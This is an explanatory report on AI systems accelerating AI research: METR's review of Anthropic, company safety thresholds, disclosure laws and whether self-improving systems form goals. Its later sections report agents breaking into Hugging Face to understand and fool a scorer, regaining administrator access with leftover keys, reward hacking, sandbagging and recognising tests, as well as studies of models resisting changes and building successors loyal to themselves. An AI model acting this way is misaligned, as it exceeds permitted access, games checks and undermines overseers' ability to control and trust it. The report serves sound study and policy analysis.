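Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended them in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show competitors how to go faster. If faster progress is dangerous,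 publishing those details would increase the danger.

That is a reasonable argument for keeping the methods secret, but it leaves the public with little more than METR's word. METR says that people will have to trust its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it, so the hidden evidence could support a wide range of conclusions.

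McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, although "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.

Two versions of an earlier Anthropic report show how much can depend on what a company chooses to publish. The public version, a risk report from August 2026, said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than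 too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than two" was literally true, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

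In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, though it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A large speed-up in research is therefore compatible with low risk from current models. The worry is that it leaves less time to prepare for later ones.

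### The companies' own figures

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several measures of how much AI contributes to their research. Most show how much work AI does or how well it performs on a test, not how much it speeds up the company's progress.

| Reported figure | What it measures | Sense of self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes more than 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code | Who or what wrote the code that the company accepted into its software | AI assists researchers |
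| Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as before | Amount of code per person | AI assists researchers |
| Claude succeeds at 76 percent of Anthropic's hardest, least-specified coding tasks | Success rate in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months | AI assists researchers, and may lead some tasks |
| Mythos Preview makes training code 52 times as fast | Result of a recurring test, up from about three times with Claude Opus 4 | AI leads a well-defined task |
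| Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research | Share of work done with only high-level human supervision in August 2026 | AI leads research under supervision |
| OpenAI has an automated "research intern" | Well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days | AI leads research under supervision |

The code figures are the least informative about the pace of research. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure measures quantity, not quality. The company adds that it doesn't reward people for writing more lines.

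The 52-fold speed-up is hard to compare with AlphaEvolve's 1 percent saving on real training runs. Engineers at AI companies have already spent years making their real training code efficient, while code in a test can leave much more room for improvement. The speed-up shows that models have become much better at this kind of work, but it doesn't mean the next Claude will train 52 times as fast.

Claude's 26 percent share of research is more relevant, and it has risen quickly. Anthropic put it at under 1 percent in February, six months earlier. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead its internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. In a February 2026 note on METR's website, Thomas Kwa used a simple model to predict 99 percent automation of AI research around 2032. Todd has newer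 evidence, since Kwa wrote before the rapid rise, but it covers only a short period, and Anthropic used its own models to rate which work Claude had led. If the remaining tasks are the hardest to automate, the share could rise much more slowly.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. People still direct the work and set the company's research priorities. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. An agent that needs help once in an eight-hour task could still save a researcher most of a day, but the need for help limits how many agents one person can supervise. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards it.

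Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that the company published them days after filing to go public. KSL reports that the listing, planned for November, could be the largest ever. Investors are likely to value a company more highly if its products are improving quickly, so Anthropic has an obvious reason to choose flattering measures. But Anthropic played down the acceleration in its public risk report in August, which is hard to explain as an attempt to impress investors. A company may also have reasons to look slower, such as to avoid alarming governments. Anthropic's interest in its stock price is a good reason to want outside checks, but it doesn't show whether any particular figure is too high or too low.

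### Can AI do research without help?

AI assistance can speed up research, but to build its own successor, an AI system would also have to choose approaches, judge results and know when to give up. A July 2026 experiment by Kirgis and colleagues tested some of these abilities. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on two research questions from papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers from them in training.

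The agents did all the engineering themselves but handled feedback and failed approaches badly. The judges, who had written the papers, rejected both results. A second test had a similar outcome when GPT-5.6 Sol worked on one of the two questions, which makes it less likely that the failure was specific to one company's model.

The judges had answered the questions themselves, so they may have favoured their own approach, although they knew the subject better than almost anyone else. Anthropic has since trained several more capable models, including those METR's estimate is based on, and nobody outside the company can repeat the test on them.

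The result nevertheless fits METR's findings at Anthropic. Agents that can do the engineering but can't manage a research project would greatly speed up people's work without replacing them. McCandlish summarises METR's view as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So there is good evidence that AI assists researchers, some evidence that it leads well-defined work under supervision, and no evidence that it can build its successor alone.

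Public records of discoveries provide a different kind of check because they count results instead of relying on staff opinions or benchmark scores. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined these records for cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. Of the three fields, algorithms matter most to the feedback loop, since better ones can make AI systems cheaper to train. But companies often keep their best algorithms secret, so the public record could stay flat while research inside the companies sped up. It could also rise because people had started using AI to search for results that nobody had thought worth the effort before.

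### How others read the findings

METR's report surprised some people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that, but the low end of its range is 1.3 times the old pace. If that is the true pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.2 times as fast, which is within the range Greenblatt expected.

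Mowshowitz was not surprised. He argues that people at the leading companies had been saying for some time that their private information pointed to fast progress, and that others should have taken them more seriously. This is a fair point, because the evidence METR saw mostly agrees with their claims. It is weaker as a general rule, because employees can share a mistaken impression, as the developers in METR's first productivity trial did when they thought AI had made them faster.

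Peter Wildeford, also quoted by Mowshowitz, concludes that outsiders can't see the acceleration in the models they can use. If so, regulators and researchers who rely on public benchmarks could learn of a speed-up only months after it starts. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress ask for the full report, by subpoena if necessary. That would let some outsiders examine the redacted evidence without revealing it to competitors.

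In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives the most dramatic reading, arguing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. METR estimated the average pace since October 2025 relative to the pace before it. That estimate does not show whether the pace is still rising, or whether it would rise without the extra staff and chips that Anthropic continues to add.

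## Where have companies and governments drawn the line, and who checks it?

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company plans to take when its models reach them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include automated AI research, but each sets a different threshold for it. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, Anthropic is roughly at its threshold, but the same pace would fall well short of OpenAI's highest threshold.

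The companies write these documents themselves and change them often. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026.

### Anthropic's two tests

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its threshold for automated research covers models that could take over all the work of a large, first-rate research team, or "dramatically accelerate" it. The research must be in a field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, weapons or AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only models' ability to do AI research, which it finds easier to assess and where it expects AI systems to be strongest.

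The company considers the threshold met if either of these is true:

1. Its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost.
2. It observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities, and automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend also has to look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

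The first test concerns what the models could do, so Anthropic could meet it without dismissing anyone. The second compares the current pace with both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has kept up over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Being faster than in a slow period is therefore not enough to meet the second test.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would make that an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. If the speed-up came from software alone, compute would still only triple, so algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient that year, which is three years' worth of improvement at the old rate.

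This second test comes closest of all the company thresholds to describing runaway growth, because it depends on whether the acceleration is likely to continue. But it leaves out whether progress would keep accelerating if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has two levels. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High capability as something that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as something that could open up unprecedented new ones. The framework of April 2025 defined both levels for AI self-improvement:

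- High means that the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024.
- Critical means fully automated AI research. The evidence could be a superhuman research agent, or a model that brings about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustainably for several months. OpenAI's example of such an improvement was the step from its model o1 to o3, which would have to take about four weeks.

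The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two levels for AI research. A model reached the first if its use had led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", though Google DeepMind gave no figure for "substantially". It reached the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

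Both companies may have revised these definitions since 2025, although OpenAI still used the High and Critical levels in November 2026.

### The same facts can cross one line and not another

The table applies these definitions to four imaginary companies.

| Situation | Anthropic's threshold | OpenAI High | OpenAI Critical | Google DeepMind's levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every researcher has an AI assistant as good as a mid-career engineer, and progress is 1.3 times as fast | No | Yes | No | Unclear, since "substantially" has no figure |
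| AI doubles the pace and the trend looks set to steepen, but people direct all the work | Yes | Probably | No | Yes, the first |
| AI could replace all the researchers at four times the cost, but a shortage of compute keeps progress at its old pace | Yes | Yes | Unclear, since the AI may not be superhuman | No |
| The company hires many more people and buys far more chips, and progress doubles with little help from AI | No | No | No | No |

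The third company has reached full automation in Anthropic's sense without any speed-up, so crossing a line isn't enough to show runaway growth. The second company has sped up a great deal, but its progress might level off as soon as it stopped buying chips.

Cost alone can determine whether an AI system meets one company's threshold but not another's. Suppose a researcher costs a company $1 million a year and an AI system that could do the same work costs $4 million. That is within Anthropic's limit of five times the cost, but hard to call "comparable", as Google DeepMind's second level requires.

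### What follows, and who decides

OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model that reaches its High capability threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI requires them during development too. Waiting until deployment to require safeguards makes less sense for self-improvement than for a model that could help someone attack a power grid. The danger to the grid mostly begins when outsiders get access, whereas a model that speeds up AI research does so inside the company, possibly months before the public can use it.

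Anthropic links its threshold to several projects. It plans to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training data that conflicts with its published principles. It also plans unconventional security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports reviewed by at least one independent expert.

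Anthropic also has a much more demanding list of what it thinks every frontier company should be able to show at this point. A company should be able to argue convincingly that even its chief executive couldn't misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. It should also treat its own safety evidence as suspect, since AI systems may have produced much of it and might have manipulated it. But Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard if other companies don't. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

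Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the company commits at this threshold to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes the roadmap's contents as public goals rather than hard commitments.

The companies also decide for themselves whether they have crossed a line. Anthropic's threshold counts as met "if we determine" that it is. An outside reviewer can publicly disagree with the company's decision but can't overrule it.

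### Has anyone crossed a line?

One OpenAI model has reached High, the lower of the company's two thresholds for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol as below it, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Four months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had put all three GPT-5.6 models below High.

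OpenAI calls Astra the first such model that it has deployed externally. That wording leaves open whether an internal model got there earlier.

OpenAI used five tests for the rating. In one, the model gets the code and logs from a failed OpenAI experiment and has to find what went wrong. In another, it has to write a small program that makes a calculation run faster on an OpenAI chip. The other three involve training a small language model faster, improving a model that has already been trained, and competing on machine learning problems.

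The largest reported difference between Astra and Sol is in how much they sped up the training of a small language model. The blogger therandomarchivist, citing OpenAI's figures in *2027*, writes that Astra cut training time by 42.87 percent and Sol by 14.59 percent. If those figures are right, Astra made training about 1.75 times as fast and Sol about 1.17 times. Mowshowitz calls Astra's result a huge jump, but notes that the two models are very close on OpenAI's own capability index. A model's overall score is therefore a poor guide to whether it will cross this line.

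None of the five tests measures how much faster OpenAI's research has become, although the company defines High by how much a model helps its researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are good enough only when combined with the company's experience of using the model, but outsiders don't have that experience.

Before widening Astra's internal use, OpenAI checked the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). One of OpenAI's worries concerns control more than speed. A model could quietly corrupt research that later decisions depend on, for example by altering test results or misreporting experiments, and this work might look ordinary and pass human review.

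Tests may also become worse at detecting when a model has crossed a line. Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when OpenAI was testing it. Mowshowitz suspects, based on mixed results, that it held back on some biology tests. A model that held back on research tests could be rated below its real ability.

#### Anthropic's disputed position

Anthropic's case is less clear. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the company has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, based on METR's November report and the wording of Anthropic's policy. METR's central estimate for the index was 1.9 times the old pace, just short of double. But the policy also counts an expected doubling, and a company that sees 1.9 and a rising trend could reasonably expect 2. The condition about causes is easier to meet, because automation only has to be a plausible explanation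 for a substantial part of the speed-up, and METR thinks AI probably caused most of it.

Cotra's reading seems at least as reasonable as the opposite one, but a fair-minded reviewer could still disagree with her. METR compared the new pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly, while the policy requires a comparison with the company's fastest extended progress. Anthropic also published lower estimates, at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5.

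Some blogs have made the unconfirmed claim that Anthropic's listing documents say it has met the twofold threshold or expects to. Mowshowitz doesn't include this among his ten main takeaways from the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which would be a surprising omission because he follows the subject closely. He does report that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, which he calls closing the loop, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that the prospectus also warns that AI-accelerated research may improve the company's models faster than it can develop safety measures for them. This warning about a possible risk doesn't show that the company has crossed a threshold.

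The same caution applies to Google. According to therandomarchivist, its co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases. If they are right, Google may be approaching its first level. But neither remark includes a rate of progress or amounts to a formal decision.

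### One outside check: the February risk report

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that part of the report with access to some non-public material and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

Much of the case rested on the staff survey. METR criticised its small sample, framing and coarse choice of answers, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". One answer can matter in a small survey. Among 20 people, for example, it is 5 percent of the total, and if the question is whether anyone thinks the model could replace a researcher, a single "yes" could change the result.

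The argument's deeper flaw was that it overlooked a large speed-up before full automation, which is probably the situation Anthropic was in by November.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of what people had learned since Opus 4.6 came out. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so in any key field. This kind of evidence takes time to accumulate and depends on outsiders using the model, so a reviewer would have much less of it for a model used only inside the company.

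METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and measures that would give earlier warning. It also wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make, but it advises people to read the first, which assesses the report as METR received it. With both versions, readers can see what Anthropic got wrong before the outside review. The review worked well as a check on Anthropic's reasoning, but METR could not make the company act on it.

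### What the law lets outsiders see

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

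The duty under California law to follow a published framework could make some voluntary promises legally binding. But Anthropic handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so California can't necessarily enforce a goal in the company's scaling policy.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess severe risks, including loss of control, and to give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models by the time they put it on the market. A company could use a model internally to speed up research for months before that report is due.

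Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators to report. SB 53 appears to have the second problem. California should receive a summary of how a company assesses the risk from its internal models. But the company doesn't have to report how fast those models are improving or how much of its research they do, so state officials could miss a doubling in its pace even if they read every required summary.

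This matters more as the gap between internal and public models grows. METR could include Anthropic's unreleased models in its estimate only because the company agreed to share their scores, which no law required.

### Reports, audits and resident inspectors

Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report a standard set of figures to them and to independent auditors. Some would help estimate whether an explosion is likely, and others would help detect one that had begun. A third group covers control: how a company decides to use a research system more widely, where such systems influence important decisions, who oversees them, and what has gone wrong.

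Standard definitions would matter as much as the duty to report. In August, Anthropic could truthfully tell the public that AI had not doubled its research speed while its private estimate was just under double. If the law required a central estimate and a range, calculated the same way each quarter, a company would find it harder to choose the most convenient description. Reports to a government could stay confidential, which would partly answer Anthropic's objection that the details would help its competitors go faster.

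Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic helped write the proposal. Their involvement doesn't commit either company, but it makes the idea harder to dismiss as one only outsiders want.

Reports still depend on what a company chooses to measure. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest two stronger options. One is independent testing before a company uses a new system internally. The other is for outside experts to work inside the company and audit or supervise its research. They compare this to how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants and how the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises banks.

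Anthropic has agreed to embedded evaluators, though Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company won't slow down on its own. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show how useful such access can be, but METR was there by invitation, and Anthropic could limit what it saw and published. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, works for the government, and the plant's owner can't decide what the inspector reports.

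Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly designed inspection powers, for example by slowing research at every company except one it favours. Governments would also have to decide which companies to cover. If the rules applied only to companies at the frontier, a company slightly behind could automate its research without inspection. Rules that applied above a fixed level of capability would cover that company, but they would also cover more and more developers as the technology spread.

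The same authors suggest that governments might limit how much capabilities can increase in a given period. Governments and companies would first have to agree on how to measure progress. At Anthropic, reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, so a company close to the limit could probably find a method that showed it was within it.

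## Must the system form goals of its own?

None of the company thresholds for automated research depends on what an AI system is trying to achieve. A company could cross all of them with systems that only did what its staff asked. But "runaway AI" suggests a machine that has decided to improve itself, regardless of what people want. Whether runaway growth needs such a machine depends partly on what "forming a goal" means.

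### Four kinds of goal formation

People use the phrase for at least four different things:

1. Choosing subtasks. An agent told to speed up a training program might first measure how long each part takes and then rewrite the slowest one.
2. Pursuing an instrumental goal that nobody asked for. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. The same agent might look for a password that gives it more chips, or try to avoid being switched off before it finishes.
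3. Learning an unintended goal in training. The agent might have learned to make programs score well on a speed test, whether or not they run faster in real use.
4. Setting research aims that no person chose. An AI system might decide what the next model should be good at, without anyone having asked for that or approved it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of an unintended goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The reward had been correct, but the agent had learned to go to that location instead of collecting the coin. Training can also go wrong because the reward is a poor measure of what the developers want. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better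 at giving correct answers.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that an agent's goals are generalisations from its training data, past rewards, instructions and surroundings, and so are never just a copy of its user's. The paper concludes that such a system is best described as having its own goals. That standard may be sensible for assigning liability, but it is too broad for recognising runaway self-improvement, because even an agent that plans a poetry reading would meet it.

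### Does runaway growth need them?

The case for saying yes is that people drive the process as long as they set its aims. For example, OpenAI's staff still choose the research priorities for its automated "research intern". If they stopped, the intern would have nothing to work towards. On this view, an AI system doesn't have a self-improvement loop of its own until it also sets the research aims.

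In Chan and colleagues' equation, growth runs away when $r$ is above 1, and this condition contains no term for goals. It is the same whether the systems work towards an aim of their own or one that a manager wrote down years ago. An instruction such as "Halve the compute needed to train a model this good, then do it again" would be enough.

People could even keep choosing a new aim for every round. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, nine doublings of software quality take about 17 months. If staff needed an extra month before each doubling to decide what to aim for next, the nine doublings would take about 26 months, and the time for each would fall from 5.5 months to about 1.5. Growth would still accelerate for a while, but no doubling could take less than a month. A company in a race would have a strong reason to hand the choice of aims to its AI systems, but it could do so with a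 general instruction to find whatever would most improve the next model. The systems would then be choosing subtasks on a very large scale.

Some small-scale evidence suggests that AI systems can improve themselves while following aims that people supply. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, put a short statement of values in the instruction file of coding agents and kept it fixed over several rounds of self-improvement. Values that favoured openness to change improved the agents' results on new data, while values that favoured conservation made them worse than with no stated values. The values also changed the size, complexity and approach of the agents' programs. When the agents could revise their own values, the differences in performance shrank. The agents didn't need to invent a purpose to improve, though their improvement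 was not runaway growth.

The reply seems right about growth. The argument that people drive the process as long as they set the aims works better as an argument about control. People keep control as long as they can change the aims and the systems follow the new ones. An unintended goal could even weaken the loop. An agent that has learned to pass tests instead of doing good research might report improvements that don't exist, which wouldn't make the next model any better.

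### What would count as evidence of a goal?

An agent can seem purposeful without having a goal of its own. It might be playing a role the prompt suggested, or it might have misunderstood its instructions. Three signs make it more likely that the goal is real.

One sign that a system has formed its own goal is that it pursues the goal across different contexts. If an agent seeks extra computing power when it writes code, plans a holiday and runs an experiment, the behaviour probably comes from the agent rather than any one prompt. If it does so only after reading a story about a power-hungry machine, role-play is more likely. Testers can also state the instructions more clearly. If the behaviour then stops, the agent had probably misread them.

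Another sign is that an agent gives up part of its score to get something else, which shows that the other thing influences its decisions. Resistance to correction is stronger evidence, especially if the agent keeps pursuing an aim after people have told it to stop or trained it to do something else. None of these signs requires the system to be conscious. The coin-collecting agent would show the first sign if it went to the same spot in every new level.

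Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested something close to resistance to correction. They trained five openly available models on statements about what the word "I" refers to when a model uses it. One version learned that it was its weights, another that it was its current running process, and others that they were their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short question-and-answer dialogues. Hao and Ho removed anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement, so the models were never told to protect anything.

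The models then had to decide whether to approve changes to themselves. Those trained to identify with their preferences rejected a plan to replace those preferences 24 percentage points more often than the original models. For models trained to identify with their goal, the rise was only 8 points. Most versions became more willing to accept changes to things they had not learned to identify with, so the training hadn't simply made them resist change in general.

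This shows that narrow training can produce a preference that nobody put into the training data. It is weaker evidence of a goal, because the models only chose from a list of options in an imaginary situation. They had no tools, and their choices had no consequences. A model that has learned to say "I am my preferences" may also be answering as such a character would, since human writing has many characters who protect what they think they are. To rule that out, researchers would have to test whether the models acted on the preference during ordinary work, when nobody had raised the subject.

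### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better test, because the agents were acting in the real world. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

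OpenAI had asked the agents to break into test programs and retrieve a piece of data as proof. They had to use one specified weakness in each program and were told that any other method would count as a failure. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

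Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the required data without using the weakness. They could have handed it in and passed, because OpenAI apparently didn't check how they had obtained it. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would go through their records and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool this imagined scorer. They broke into Hugging Face partly because they expected to find clues there about how the scorer worked.

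Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were motivated more by understanding the scorer than by stealing answers. They had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 66 in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure more generally. Twenty-one mentioned helping their peers. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of their analysis.

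A misread instruction doesn't explain the attack. The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task, and many agents wrote that it was out of scope. One agent's reasoning for going ahead was "task impossible, peers doing it". Very few considered alerting a person, and none tried to. However, some agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, and OpenAI had trained its models to work together in some settings.

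In most of this, the agents were pursuing instrumental goals that nobody had asked for. They attacked a company to learn about a scorer, so that they could fool it and pass a test. Those goals probably served an unintended goal learned in training, since the agents pursued a passing score by means that the instructions ruled out. OpenAI found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the main model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely.

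The agents also came close to setting their own research aims. One agent coordinated much of the work, sending hundreds of assignments to others on projects that no person had chosen. But those projects served a test that people had set. The agents were not trying to build a better model, and the incident doesn't suggest that they would have done so if left alone.

The evidence on the three signs of a goal is mixed. Some agents made a sacrifice to help the rest by volunteering for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. The sacrifice was often small, however, because many of these agents already expected the scorer to disqualify them. One that gave up a large remaining budget reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

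The behaviour seems to persist less across contexts. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. A fixed drive to break into other systems would probably not fall that much. But the tendency may remain at a lower rate. If 700 agents had joined the attack under the original conditions, a hundredfold drop would leave seven. During the incident, one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others.

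There is little evidence on whether the agents would resist correction, because nobody at OpenAI told them to stop during the attack. The agents did sometimes accept correction from one another. One agent asked on the message board whether it could email a stranger for access to some data, and dropped the idea after another agent objected on ethical grounds.

### Could a goal pass to the next generation?

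When models help to build their successors, an unintended goal could spread without any plan. Suppose a model has learned to prioritise looking correct over being correct, and its company uses it to write practice problems for the next model and grade the answers. The grades would favour answers that look good, and the next model would learn from those grades. If that model then graded its own successor's answers, the fault could grow with every generation. Chan and colleagues also warn of a more deliberate route, in which misaligned systems "poison" the development of the models that follow them.

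Unintended habits have already spread in this way. According to The Deep Feed's *OpenAI traces goblin quirk in GPT-5 models to personality training feedback loop* (2026), OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had scored answers with creature metaphors more highly, and the habit then spread into broader training data. The habit was not a goal, but it spread across several model versions without anyone intending it.

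A trait may even pass through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which a model instructed to be obsessed with cats wrote sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on such numbers, sometimes showed a preference for cats too. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. If that is right, the effect may matter less when a company trains a whole new model. Hao and Ho also used LoRA and didn't test whether their results would hold with full training.

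Faults can also build up when a model learns from itself. In Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, a model answers a request with a short remark added, such as "Excellent". Training then makes the same model more likely to give that answer without the remark, and the updated model supplies the answers for the next round. The experiment used 20 harmful requests, all of which the models initially refused or answered safely.

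After many rounds, Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 94 percent of a separate set of 440 unsafe requests, up from 26 percent, and Alibaba's Qwen3 complied with 97 percent, up from 31 percent. Their results in mathematics and instruction-following held up, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the problem. When the remark was "Do not help with my request", compliance stayed about the same or fell. Training on randomly chosen harmless requests didn't cause the effect, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues found particular harmless requests that did.

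These figures come from the point in training where the effect was strongest, and each round updated the model on only one answer, a far smaller change than the step from one commercial model to the next. The models also lost a safeguard rather than gaining a goal. Still, the experiment shows that repeatedly training a model on its own acceptable answers can change it in ways nobody intended.

Hao and Ho studied the deliberate route by asking each model to choose how to set up a more capable successor that would replace it. The options were to train the successor as the model's own continuation, as an independent system that put the model's instructions above the human operator's, or as a system that followed the operator.

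| What the model had learned to identify with | Its own continuation | Puts the model first | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (original models) | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Its running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

Models were much more likely to build a continuation of themselves if they identified with something that a successor could share. This is worrying because companies might describe a model that way without expecting it to affect how the model builds others. But the answers depend heavily on the options offered. In another scenario, which had no option to follow the operator, the original models chose to keep their own preferences in the successor 98 percent of the time, even though they had almost always put the operator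 in charge when they could.

There is no public evidence that an unintended goal has passed from one generation of leading models to the next. In a similar-looking episode at OpenAI on 19 July, agents from another internal model regained administrator access to the company's systems using keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage. Those files gave them the means to regain access, but the agents had not necessarily inherited the goal through training. OpenAI later stopped training models derived from the one behind most of the attack, and it plans to filter AI-generated training data more strictly.

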